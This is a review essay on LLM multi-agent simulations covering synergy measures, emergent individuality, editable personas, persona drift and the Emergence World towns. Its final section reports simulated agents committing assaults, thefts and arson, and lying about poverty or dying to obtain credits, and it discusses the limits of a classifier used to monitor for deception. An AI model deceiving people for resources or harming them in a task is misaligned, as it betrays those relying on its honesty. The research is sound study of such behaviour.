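Riedl wanted to know whether a group was more than a collection of separate guessers. He used partial information decomposition, a method that divides up the information that several sources give about an outcome. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit.

With two sources X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, the joint information has four parts:

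I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. The information in X₁ alone is the redundant part plus the part unique to X₁, and likewise for X₂.

The clearest example of synergy is exclusive-or. If two fair coins are tossed, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the outcome is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match.

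| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether X₁ is 0 or 1, so the first coin alone gives zero bits about Y. The same is true of the second coin. Together, the two coins determine Y, giving one bit. Because each coin alone gives zero bits, the redundant and unique parts must all be zero, and the whole bit is synergistic. If both coins always showed the same face as Y, the bit would instead be redundant.

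Riedl's main pairwise test uses two agents' current guesses as the sources and both agents' next guesses as the outcome. He subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess (18.3 if the target is 183) and sorts the results into low and high. The group's score is the median synergy across the 45 pairs that ten agents form. The agents never communicate, but the feedback depends on their combined total, so one agent's next guess can depend on both current guesses together.

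Another test asks whether the group's error, meaning the total minus the target, predicts the next error better than the agents' separate guesses do:

score = I(error now; error next) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; error next)

A positive score suggests synergy. A negative one settles little, because information that all ten agents share gets subtracted ten times.

### Shuffling away the coordination

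Short records of guesses can produce a positive score by chance, so Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled versions of the same data. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round. Suppose one agent always guesses 18 and another always guesses 19. After shuffling, their guesses still add up to 37 in every round, but neither agent consistently guesses the same number. If the score drops, the original score depended on which agent made which guess.

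The other kind of shuffle moves short blocks of guesses to different times without changing the guesses. This disrupts how agents respond to one another over time, so if the score stays as high, mutual adjustment can't explain it. Riedl subtracted the median shuffled score from the real one and tested whether the differences tended to be above zero.

| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
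|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group-error test (p) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Three agents predict the next group error (p) | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The first two rows give evidence of synergy in every condition, though it is weakest in the third condition. By contrast, the last row shows that the current guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error only with the added instruction. Even then, three agents predicted it no better than the best pair among them, and Riedl takes this to mean that the information was largely redundant. The instruction seems to have aligned the agents with a common signal more than it created synergy.

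Some of what the agents wrote suggests that they tried to complement each other's guesses. One agent chose 8 to cover the lower end in case others picked 9 or 10. Another stayed in the middle because it expected others to guess on either side of it. These agents were thinking about the rest of the group, as the prompt asked them to, but they could not check whether the others were guessing as they expected.

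### Stable differences between agents

Riedl also tested whether agents in a group consistently guessed higher or lower than others, or changed their guesses at different rates. Personas increased the number of GPT-4.1 groups with such differences, and the added instruction increased it further. Results were similar for the other models, except the smallest.

| Model | Groups with differences: plain / personas / personas and instruction | Groups that found the target, same order |
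|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 / 92 / 80% | 11 / 14 / 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68 / 77 / 86% | 53 / 59 / 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64 / 77 / 86% | 60 / 75 / 71% |
| Qwen3 | 89 / 94 / 97% | 51 / 71 / 58% |

In most groups, differences developed between agents even with the plain prompt. The agents started from identical contexts, but chance made some early guesses higher than others, and each agent then read its own history. Riedl attributes these differences to noise and drift. With personas, each agent's context keeps its own persona text throughout, so the differences have a more stable source.

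The content of the personas seems to have mattered very little. None of the 20 personas had a detectable effect on success, speed, synergy or redundancy, and groups with more varied personas did no better than groups with similar ones. Perhaps personas help just by making the ten contexts different. This would be easy to test by giving the agents numbers or meaningless labels instead of careers and hobbies.

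Differences between agents were not enough for success, since agents running the small Llama model differed a lot from one another but rarely found the target. For GPT-4.1, success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Personas appear to have helped Gemini and Qwen3, but both did slightly worse with personas and the instruction than with personas alone. Qwen3 also needed an extra line in its prompts telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering, because it could otherwise keep reasoning without answering.

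### When synergy goes with success

Riedl then asked whether synergy and redundancy predicted which GPT-4.1 groups would succeed. Neither did so by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). The coefficient is on the log-odds scale, so each extra unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for a unit of synergy by about 1.27 (e^0.24). Riedl's explanation is that a group needs both a common aim, which shows up as redundancy, and different contributions, which show up as synergy. A group would lack different contributions if all ten agents guessed 18, and it would lack a common aim if they guessed at random.

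This is plausible, but the statistical support is modest. Riedl randomised the prompts, not the amount of synergy, so something else may have produced both the synergy and the success. Successful games end early, which leaves less time for synergy to develop. To make groups comparable, he measured only the first ten rounds, but about 23% of groups had finished by then. He corrected for these missing groups using the difficulty of their targets. A separate analysis tested whether the added instruction improved success by increasing synergy, and the result just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.053).

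### Should "emergence" mean synergy?

Riedl and Rosas, who want to reserve "emergence" for synergy, use this experiment as one of their main examples. They would apply the same test to parts of a neural network, groups of agents, and people working with AI. They complain that AI researchers use "synergy" for several different ideas, whereas information decomposition separates it from redundancy. A single performance score would not distinguish an ensemble that succeeds because its members duplicate one another from a group that depends on complementary members, though the first is robust to losing a member and the second can collapse.

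They also ask researchers to state which parts, outcome and time interval they chose, and to report results for at least one alternative. A synergy score isn't enough to support a claim about a mechanism, since simple pairwise rules can produce complicated joint behaviour. Researchers would also have to remove or change a component and measure the effect. These rules seem good even for people who don't want to redefine emergence.

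The method has no agreed definition of redundancy. With two sources, there are three equations and four unknown parts, so one part has to be defined separately. This isn't a problem for exclusive-or, where all the parts but one are zero, but it is when Y is 1 only if both coins are 1. Each coin then gives 0.311 bits by itself, and the two together give 0.811. A common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the individual amounts, which leaves 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also present a method based on what someone could reveal about the pair without revealing anything about either coin, which gives 0.311 bits of synergy for the same example. If independent coins can't be redundant, the synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311, or about 0.19 bits.

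More mathematics may not resolve this. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three requirements, each a natural extension of ordinary information theory, cannot all hold together. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) challenges the usual way of extending the method beyond two sources. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) shows that the synergistic parts of a system can add up to more than all the information in it. In exclusive-or, for example, any two of X₁, X₂ and Y determine the third, with one bit of synergy each time, which makes three bits of synergy in a system that contains only two bits of information. Riedl's pairwise test avoids the problems specific to three or more sources, but it still needs a definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is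 best for every purpose and recommend reporting a second one.

A more practical problem is that in short records, even unrelated coin tosses would appear to carry information about each other. If two agents' guesses are each classed as low or high, there are four possible combinations in one round and four in the next, which makes sixteen cells to fill. Ten rounds provide only nine transitions. Riedl's smoothing method adds half an imaginary observation to each cell, which would add eight imaginary observations to the nine real ones. The shuffled data have much the same bias, so subtracting their scores helps, but it still leaves some choices to the analyst.

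One of those choices reverses the results. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed straight-line trends, he found pairwise synergy with the plain prompt and with personas, but not with the added instruction (p = 0.991). When he instead compared the groups with simulated agents that only halve the range, the added instruction was the only condition with significant synergy (p = 0.025). He considers the second comparison stricter and closer to the question, which is reasonable, but it is still hard to say from these data alone which prompt produces the most synergy.

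Synergy can also be present in trivial systems. Two coin flips combined by exclusive-or have as much synergy as a one-bit result allows. In the guessing game, the group-error test gave its strongest result for the groups with the plain prompt, and Riedl describes those groups as failing to settle into coordinated behaviour. Riedl and Rosas warn that the test's score can be positive without synergy if the individual guesses predict almost nothing. Riedl also says that synergy implies neither sophisticated thought nor consciousness.

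The naming game has the opposite problem. In their reply to Barrie and Törnberg, Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if local interactions produce coordination across a population without central authority. The agreement on M fits this definition. But in a group where every agent says M, one agent's choice reveals everyone else's, so knowing a second agent's choice adds nothing. Across the Claude groups, some of which settled on Q, any one agent's choice identifies its group's winning letter, so the information is entirely redundant. The 40 Llama 3 groups all settled on the same letter, so there is no information to divide. The strongest collective bias in the experiment would therefore get a synergy score of zero unless the researcher looked at the early rounds, when the combination of several agents' choices might still have affected how the group reached M.

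## Agents that write their own identity

In Riedl's guessing game, agents that started from the same text came to play differently because each one read back its own earlier guesses. An agent's history can evidently shape its behaviour partly as a persona would. Other researchers have studied what sort of character forms when agents in a much freer world have no persona, or when agents are given one they may edit.

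### Ten agents on an empty grid

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) describes a simulation of ten agents that began without personalities or memories. All ten used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The simulation ran for 100 steps on an empty 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges were joined. At the start, the agents differed only in their names, which were numbers, and their randomly assigned positions.

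At every step, the harness called the model three times for each agent, to generate a message to nearby agents, a summary of the agent's situation, and a move, which was either one cell in any of four directions or "stay". Every prompt contained the agent's name, its coordinates, an instruction and its memory. The memory was a single string containing the summary from the previous step, and each new summary replaced the old one. The prompts for the message and the summary also included any messages that agents within five cells had just sent. As the paper describes it, the prompt for the move did not, so a message could affect where an agent went only through the agent's summary.

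An agent's five-cell range covered 121 of the 2,500 cells. With nine others placed at random, only about 36% of agents would start with anyone to talk to, so chance determined which agents could talk early on.

The agents soon began to behave differently from one another. Agents that met others often chose to stay where they were, whereas agents 3 and 7 hardly ever did. Agents 5 and 8 began to stay put only after joining a group. Agent 9 is a partial exception, since it had company only at the first step but still stayed put repeatedly.

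The messages also diverged. One agent kept mentioning a hill and another a cave system, although the grid was empty. Such inventions spread within groups, much as Ines's backlog did in the reading club. Agent 0 added the hashtags #cooperation and #competition to a message at step 1. Agent 1 copied them, the group used them until step 34, and agent 8 picked them up when it joined. Takata and colleagues interpret this as the formation of a social norm, but copying seems enough to explain it, because each agent had the hashtags in its context when it wrote. A program that scores text for six emotions detected mostly joy. The fear scores of agents 0 and 1 rose at the same moments, while the scores of another group's members did not change together.

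The journal version, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* (2024), reports a more useful comparison, which varied how far messages could travel and ran each setting ten times. Agents rarely stayed put when they couldn't hear each other. They often stayed put when messages travelled 5 to 25 cells, but less often when messages travelled much further. The model and prompts were the same throughout, so hearing other agents seems to have caused them to stay put.

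### A personality test before and after

The claim about personality depends on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. Each type has four letters, one per scale, such as I for introversion or E for extraversion. Takata and colleagues gave every agent the 93 questions at the start and again after step 100. At the start, nine agents came out as INFJ and one as INTJ. At the end, there were four ISTJs, three ENTJs, an ESFJ, an ESTJ and an ISFJ.

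Takata and colleagues conclude that these personalities emerged from interaction, but even agents that could hear nobody moved away from INFJ. ENTJ was the most common type at every communication range, including zero. Memory alone was apparently enough to change the isolated agents, which read their own summaries for 100 steps. Messages did add variety, because more types appeared when agents could talk.

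The test probably doesn't measure a lasting trait. For each question, the team replaced the instruction in the movement prompt and kept the agent's name, coordinates and memory. The model never changed, so an agent's answers could change only with those few lines of text. Deleting the memory at step 100 would make the prompt the same as at the start except for the coordinates, and the agent should test as INFJ again. Its personality was stored in that memory, a summary of at most 256 tokens that it rewrote at every step, so the summary from step 99 might have produced a different type.

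The four letters can also exaggerate small changes. With 93 questions on four scales, each scale has about 23. If an agent answers 12 of them one way and 11 the other, changing one answer can flip its letter. At the start, each agent's answers were close to evenly split on three of the scales. INFJ and ESTJ differ in those three letters, so a handful of changed answers could turn one into the other. The fourth letter, J, did not change in any agent.

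At the start, eight of the agents gave identical answers to all 93 questions. This supports the test, because it means sampling noise was probably small and the later differences reflect what was in the agents' memories. But a personality trait should also show in behaviour, and the test results match the agents' behaviour poorly. Agents 3 and 7, which apparently never joined a group, tested as extraverts, while agents 1, 2 and 4, which spent time in groups, tested as introverts. Repeating the test at several steps would show whether the types last, and comparing the types with the agents' later movements would show whether they predict behaviour.

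Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, objects that experiments like this one don't make explicit how agents come to differ. Liu thinks that storing reflections as text cannot change who an agent is and that reflections should edit its internal parameters. To test this, Liu simulated five identical agents without a language model. Each moved between four states, such as calm and impulsive, and had its own random sequence of experiences. When reflections changed the probabilities of moving between states, the agents diverged over 600 steps. When the program only recorded the reflections, all five agents kept the same probabilities.

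They could hardly have done anything else, because nothing in the simulation read the recorded text. LLM agents do read their notes, and the agents on the grid diverged when only text could change them. Liu later added a real language model and found that it described the five agents in distinct voices. But the model's prompt included each agent's numerical profile, so the experiment had already supplied personas.

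### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a persona and then tried running them without one. Their agent, Eko, is a coding assistant connected to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko receives a text description of every object and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. The harness opens each session with the word "Begin" and prompts the agent to continue whenever it stops, without setting a goal or keeping score.

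Once an hour, the harness clears the context and resets the island but keeps the agent's files. These include a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and a persona file called SOUL.md. The persona file describes Eko as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning, so the agents have an assigned disposition even though they have no assigned activity.

Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours there. They stacked towers, climbed hills, drew patterns with the cubes, bowled with the rock and tested how throwing works. They had started with identical files on identical islands, but their histories diverged. Twelve of them wrote down how to combine a jump with a move, which helps an agent reach the high platforms. Agent 12 never recorded this and never got onto a platform. It spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, including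 a clock, a butterfly and a sailboat.

An agent's own notes could also hold it back. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed, and this mistaken note worked much like an instruction until the agent eventually tried again at a greater height. This time the rock stayed where it was put, and further tests showed that throwing it hard produced new cubes.

Cloos and colleagues tested the effect of memory by editing the experienced agents' memory files and measuring their performance on four tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. Deleting the notes on a technique made agents worse at the task that required it, while deleting a false belief made them better. The edits didn't change the model, so they are good evidence that what an agent had written affected what it could do.

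### What five agents without a persona can show

The evidence on the persona is much thinner. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents on Claude Code without SOUL.md and with a reduced system prompt. Over thirty hours, the number of different kinds of activity these agents tried was not clearly different from that of the original thirteen.

This is enough to reject the idea that the agents kept busy only because a file described them as curious. Some agents with the file occasionally rested, answering each automatic prompt with a single dot. If the agents without the file had done nothing but rest, a sample of five would have been enough to show the difference.

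A moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose the counts have the same standard deviation, s, in both groups. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

s × √(1/13 + 1/5) ≈ 0.53s

and a 95% interval extends about 1.1s on either side of the observed difference. With invented figures, if the standard deviation is three activities, then finding no difference at all would still be compatible with a persona that adds three activities or removes three.

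The measure also has a ceiling because, as Cloos and colleagues point out, a language model assigned the activities to a fixed list of labels, and an agent could not score higher than the number of labels. Slow explorers have time to catch up over thirty hours, so the first few hours are a more sensitive comparison. An agent that bowls for ten hours scores the same for bowling as one that tries it once, so a persona could change how agents divide their time without changing the count. The rerun also removed two pieces of text together, and their effects might have cancelled out, though that would be quite a coincidence.

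The model and the harness probably already produce most of the behaviour that SOUL.md specifies. Telling an agent to continue after every pause pushes it to find something else to do. The harness also cleared the ground every hour, which may have influenced agent 9. From hour 15 onwards, it laid out a different pattern each hour, including a sundial and the constellations.

### A persona that the agent may edit

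In *MicroVerse*, agents can revise their own personas. Twenty-five agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, live in a simulated desert where they lose water every turn and die when they run out. Each agent has two profiles, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The original is fixed, and the current one starts as a copy that the agent can revise. The characters range from Veyra, a medic who will not refuse aid to the dying, to Mire, who has no moral boundaries.

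Agents write their own memories and rate the importance of each from 1 to 10. As in Smallville, reflection begins once the ratings of new memories add up to a threshold. The harness then shows the agent both profiles and its most important memories, and prompts it to decide whether to change the current profile. Any revision appears in every later prompt, so an agent that revises its profile reads its own notes where other harnesses put the persona.

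The pilot had nine runs of up to 300 turns. A later review of the profiles found 111 added moral boundaries. The most common theme was self-deception, which 27 of them (24%) concerned. Sela, a teacher, resolved not to lie to herself about being afraid. Seraveth, a disgraced negotiator, wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

The prompts never mention self-deception, so the agents did not copy the theme from their instructions. Some of it may come from the personas, since Seraveth's original profile told her to trust no one fully, least of all herself. The instructions also favour moral subjects indirectly, by telling agents to rate a memory 10 if it involves betraying or upholding a central value, and 9 if it involves coming to the edge of a core boundary. Such memories trigger reflection sooner and are among those the agent sees when it reflects.

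A second experiment varied the threshold, with one run of 40 turns at each setting.

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average turn of first revision | Survivors out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

Each of these agents revised its profile once. Much of the trend follows from the thresholds themselves. An agent can reach a threshold of 40 with eight memories rated 5. Since it can record only one memory per turn, reaching 150 within 40 turns requires a memory every turn, with an average rating of 3.75. There were also very few revisions. If six revisions fell at random among two groups of 25 agents, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 19% of the time. The experiment confirms that a lower threshold gives agents more chances to revise, but eight revisions are too few to show whether it affects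 what they write.

### Hale's five revisions

Hale is a water trader who made a fortune selling at extortionate prices in the dry season, and his profile calls him "constitutionally allergic to charity". His one moral boundary is that he will not seize by force what he can sell instead. He died before he could reflect in six of the nine pilot runs, but in one he lived long enough to revise his profile five times.

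Hale never completed a trade in that run. Trading is difficult in this world because two agents must stand next to each other and submit exactly matching offers on the same turn. Hale's revisions began to focus on his own conduct. He wrote that he had failed his boundaries through "reorganization" rather than clear choice, and later used the term "search-theater" for appearing to search without searching effectively. His final profile described him as "capable of self-deception".

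The components may have combined here, since the persona described Hale as a trader, his memory contained no completed trades, and the reflection prompt included both along with a question about whether he had changed. But Haiku 4.5 might write in this confessional way about any agent that keeps failing at something. Running the same world without personas would help to tell these explanations apart, but *MicroVerse* leaves that check for future work.

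Early deaths make causal claims even harder to support. Only about 5% of the helpful characters survived their pilot runs, whereas Mire survived four out of nine. An agent can reflect only if it survives long enough to collect its memories, so the added boundaries come disproportionately from agents that happened to last.

The deaths also make it harder to compare levels of scarcity. A device in the middle of the desert produced about 37 units of water per turn, while the basic needs of 25 agents came to 25, 50 or 75 units depending on the condition. In the first set of runs, nine agents changed their profiles in the mildest condition and four in each of the harsher ones. This is more likely because dead agents cannot edit their profiles than because hardship makes moral identity more stable. Even in the mildest condition, 22 of the 25 agents died, and all agents received the same warning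 that there was not enough water for everyone, so none of the three conditions shows what agents write when nothing suggests their survival is at risk.

Showing an agent both its original and current profiles may also suggest that they should differ. The reflection prompt discourages change by stating that most reflections change nothing, but the general instructions encourage it by ending with "become whoever you become". Hiding the original profile during reflection would show how much displaying it contributes to changes in the agent's profile.

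Counting boundaries can overstate how much the characters changed. In the mildest condition of the first set, the seven ruthless characters gained a net nine boundaries, but after the team merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest by subject, the net gain in boundaries that protect other people was one. The world also didn't enforce boundaries, so an agent could add one and ignore it on the next turn. Hale's confession is a change in how he described himself, and his later actions would have to show whether his behaviour changed too.

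### Stances that depart from an assigned identity

None of this involved a direct attempt to talk an agent out of its persona. Liu cites research by Zhang and others as showing that agents form stances that "can override their preset identities". This research goes back to *Evolving Collective Cognition in Human-Agent Hybrid Societies* (Zhang, 2025), which is about how agents form stances and boundaries. The current version of the paper Liu cites makes a more limited claim. In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) assigned thirty agents, ten per group, to be environmental advocates, supporters of economic growth or neutral residents. They then presented the agents with rational or emotional arguments, either environmental or economic, and asked for their position on a seven-point scale and their trust in the source.

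In ten runs per condition with GPT-4o, rational environmental arguments produced the largest average departure from the assigned position, 1.30 points. In separate interviews after emotional economic appeals, eight of the ten environmental advocates moved from 7 to 6, admitted that economic needs matter and gave the source a low trust rating. A score of 6 still indicates environmental advocacy, so these agents had made a concession without giving up their assigned identity.

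Talking to one another seems to have made agents more likely to change position despite low trust in the source. With the emotional economic appeal, an average of 17.3% did so. When agents received the same statements in isolation, the rate was about 10 points lower. The rate varied a lot between runs, though, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. In the interviews it was 11 out of 30 (37%), so these examples come from an unusually responsive group.

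A separate test sorted agents into the three camps before and after persuasion. After the rational environmental arguments, 12 of 30 agents changed camp, compared with 2 to 7 after each of the other three kinds of argument. This is closer to an override, although a change of camp can also be a move into or out of neutrality.

The results depend heavily on the model. Each range below covers the average departures after the four kinds of argument.

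| Model | Average departure from the assigned position |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 to 1.33 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.29 to 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.95 to 2.00 |

Llama's agents departed from their starting positions by about two points whether the arguments favoured the environment or the economy, which does not look much like persuasion. If the three groups started at 7, 4 and 1, a model that ignored the personas and answered 4 for everybody would depart by 3, 0 and 3 points, an average of 2. That would be persona drift, and it could happen without any debate. This remains a guess because there was only one set of interviews per model and condition, but the individual answers would be enough to check it.

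Zhang and colleagues also ran ten GPT-4o agents in a simulated café for 75 steps. Each persona described some of the other characters. Mason, a staff member, and Jonas, a tourist, did not appear in each other's personas and exchanged no messages in the first 50 steps. They then exchanged 25 messages in the last 25 steps, more than any other pair. The share of all messages sent to people missing from the sender's original persona rose from 25% in the first phase to 44% in the last. The acquaintances written into the personas evidently did not determine who would talk to whom.

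The researchers did only one run, and they intervened in it. One of them took part in the conversation, and at steps 51 and 52, just as the final phase began, the team added a confrontation and instructions on how to respond. Those texts may have contributed to the new partnership.

Mason and Jonas discussed frameworks, metrics and documentation, which are odd topics for a café worker and a tourist. Words about coordination appeared in 37 of the last 194 messages, compared with 3 of the 441 before. Zhang and colleagues think an unresolved problem kept the two agents talking, since Jonas repeatedly objected that too much structure would be rigid. But the pair also sound like consultants, one of the roles that Lu and colleagues found at the assistant end of their axis in other models. GPT-4o's default assistant character may have been coming through both personas. If so, Mason and Jonas had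 so much to say to each other partly because both were speaking as that character.

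## Emergence World: the same roles and rules with different models

If a model's default character shows through the personas it plays, the same cast should form a different society when run on a different model. The company Emergence AI tested this in a simulated town called Emergence World and published the results in May 2026. It ran five copies of the town for 15 days each, with ten agents that had the same names, roles, rules and starting resources in every copy. Four of the copies each used one model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mix of all four models.

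The town has more than 40 locations, and its time and weather match New York's. Agents can read real news and search the internet. They act by calling tools. Akkil and colleagues provided more than 120 of these, many of which work only in one place. For example, an agent can file a complaint only at the police station. An agent's energy falls constantly, and recharging it costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can win more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on the grants. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero or when the others vote to remove it.

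### What an agent reads before it acts

At the start of every turn, the harness builds a new system prompt from its database. The prompt includes a paragraph describing the agent's role, and this paragraph is the same in all five worlds. Kade, the risk researcher, is told to bet its resources on uncertain outcomes. Flora, the resource strategist, is told to push for taxes and penalties that make doing nothing expensive. Anchor, the conflict mediator, is told to create real stakes through methods including "physical confrontations".

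Agents have three kinds of memory: an automatic record of events, a diary, and a set of labels for their relationships. To create a label, an agent calls a tool and picks one of 20 types, such as collaborator, rival or romantic partner. Later prompts list the other agent under a heading such as "Close Bonds" or "Tensions", with the label, the level of trust, the number of interactions and a reason. If Flora labels Mira, the behaviour analyst, a romantic partner on day 3, the harness may have reduced their early conversations to a summary by day 10. Flora still reads the label before every action, so it works much like an extra line in her persona.

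Agents can also write to a "soul", a list of convictions that, according to the prompt, override everything else. The roles were identical at the start, but each agent could then add to its identity, as agents could in *MicroVerse*.

Agents get the shared rules from several places. The constitution, which they can read in full at the town hall, has five articles covering amendments, voting, contribution, changes of identity and the economy. The bans on crime are in the prompt and a tool description. The prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore influence, one of the needs an agent has to maintain, but also says that physical violence is criminal. It explains how to steal credits in the same bullet point that calls theft illegal. The ban on arson appears only in the description of the arson tool, which tells the agent to use it "only if your character is driven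 to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. But the wording makes it harder to call the resulting crimes unspecified, because an agent that throws a punch is also following a suggestion when it breaks the rule. Akkil and colleagues also list deception and hoarding among the explicit prohibitions, but neither ban appears in the prompt, articles and tool descriptions they print. Elsewhere they say that deception breaks no explicit rule.

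### Five towns

Akkil and colleagues scored each world on eleven measures, which they call Agent World Indicators. These include the number of survivors, the number of crimes (successful punches, thefts and arsons), the share of votes in favour of proposals, and the number of articles added to the constitution.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Articles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
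| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Highest turnout, close to 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok | 0, after about four days | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | No votes | 0 |

The crime figures come from the company's own account by Akkil and colleagues. For the mixed world, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, fewer than the company's total, and neither source explains the difference.

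The Grok town, which press reports describe as destroying itself through violence, had about 46 crimes a day, roughly the same rate as the Gemini town, where everybody survived. A punch cannot kill an agent directly. Theft is more likely to have contributed to the deaths, because a thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and agents need credits to recharge. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian newspaper report, breaks the Grok total down into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. For the Gemini town, Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* gives 507 physical conflicts and 111 arsons, which leaves 65 thefts. That is about 18 thefts a day in the Grok town and 4 in the Gemini town. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but died because they did not take the actions they needed to get energy.

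The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day. One was a tax on inactivity, proposed by Flora, whose role came close to specifying one. A proposal passes once seven of the ten agents support it, including the proposer, so six more votes are enough. This explains why the average proposal received only 5.7 votes, but not why so few of them were against. The prompt included an instruction to weigh the pros and cons and not simply vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues call the result a rubber stamp, although they also see the number of votes as a sign of active participation.

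The worlds also differed in how agents labelled one another. To measure variety, Akkil and colleagues used Simpson's index:

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of labels of type i. If half the labels were "collaborator" and half "rival", D would be 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. The Claude agents used 5 of the 20 types and scored 0.65, while those in the mixed world used 12 and scored 0.81. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the mixed world's relationships were richer. If each model tends to use a few labels of its own, putting four models together will raise the index even if the agents have no influence on one another.

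Agents in the mixed world proposed creating a new member, Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but no such agent ever appeared. The three surviving agents still spent several days preparing for Lux, adopting a welcome protocol and publishing a letter whose subtitle began "Your Arrival Changes Everything". Like Ines's catalogue backlog, Lux existed only in text that agents kept reading, but this time the mistake came from the harness, which uses another language model to administer the town hall.

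### Checking lies against the ledger

Crimes are easy to count because each one requires a particular tool, but agents lie in ordinary speech. To find the lies, Akkil and colleagues ran all 70,489 logged actions through a classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in batches of 50. It flagged 81 actions as deception.

They then checked every flag against the records. The credit ledger lists each transfer, theft and reward, and the logs show how agents voted and what their tool calls did. If an agent says it has no credits and will shut down unless somebody sends one, the ledger shows whether it is telling the truth.

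| World | Flagged as deception | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the false alarms were true statements that the classifier had labelled as fabrications. For example, it flagged a Gemini agent's complaint that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, but both accusations were true according to the logs. In other cases, an agent had openly offered credits for a vote, which may be improper but is not a lie. Some claims could not be checked, such as an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger, which no tool allows.

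The Claude town was the only one without crime, but it had the most confirmed deceptions of any world. All 18 were false claims of poverty. The count is high partly because a single claim sent to five agents counts five times, and all 29 flags in that town came from about six episodes. The Claude town also lasted much longer than the Grok town, and both had roughly one confirmed deception a day.

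The other 11 flags came from experiments in which agents spread false claims to see whether others would believe them. Anvil told Spark, "You push the false claim as a public blog or billboard post." Akkil and colleagues set these 11 flags aside because it is debatable whether an experiment the agents declared in advance counts as a violation.

The ledger can show that a statement was false, but not always that the agent knew it was false. In the mixed world, Genome tried to transfer a credit, and two seconds after the transfer failed, it announced that it had sent the credit. This could have been a mistake. The claims of poverty are stronger evidence that an agent knew, because the prompt states the agent's balance at the start of each turn. One Grok agent repeatedly announced that it was dying while it held about 15 credits.

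Checking the flags corrected the false alarms but could not find lies that the classifier had missed. The classifier received only the first 300 characters of each action's details, and some batches went unclassified because calls to the model failed. It may also have missed more lies in the Gemini town, where the agents used a related model. Akkil and colleagues therefore treat the counts as minimums.

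The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days, so someone who stopped watching after a week would have missed all its known deceptions. This counts against the suggestion in Emergence World that operators could predict how a world will turn out from its first week, which was based on the crime counts having already diverged by then.

### Mira and Flora

Every world has a Mira and a Flora, which has caused some confusion about which world the famous pair lived in. *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, a Romanian news report, places them in the Gemini town. That cannot be right for the published run, because the survival figures count removal by vote as a death and the Gemini town ended with all ten of its original agents. The episode happened in the mixed world, where both agents also ran on Gemini. Verdict's report of the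 company's announcement places it there too.

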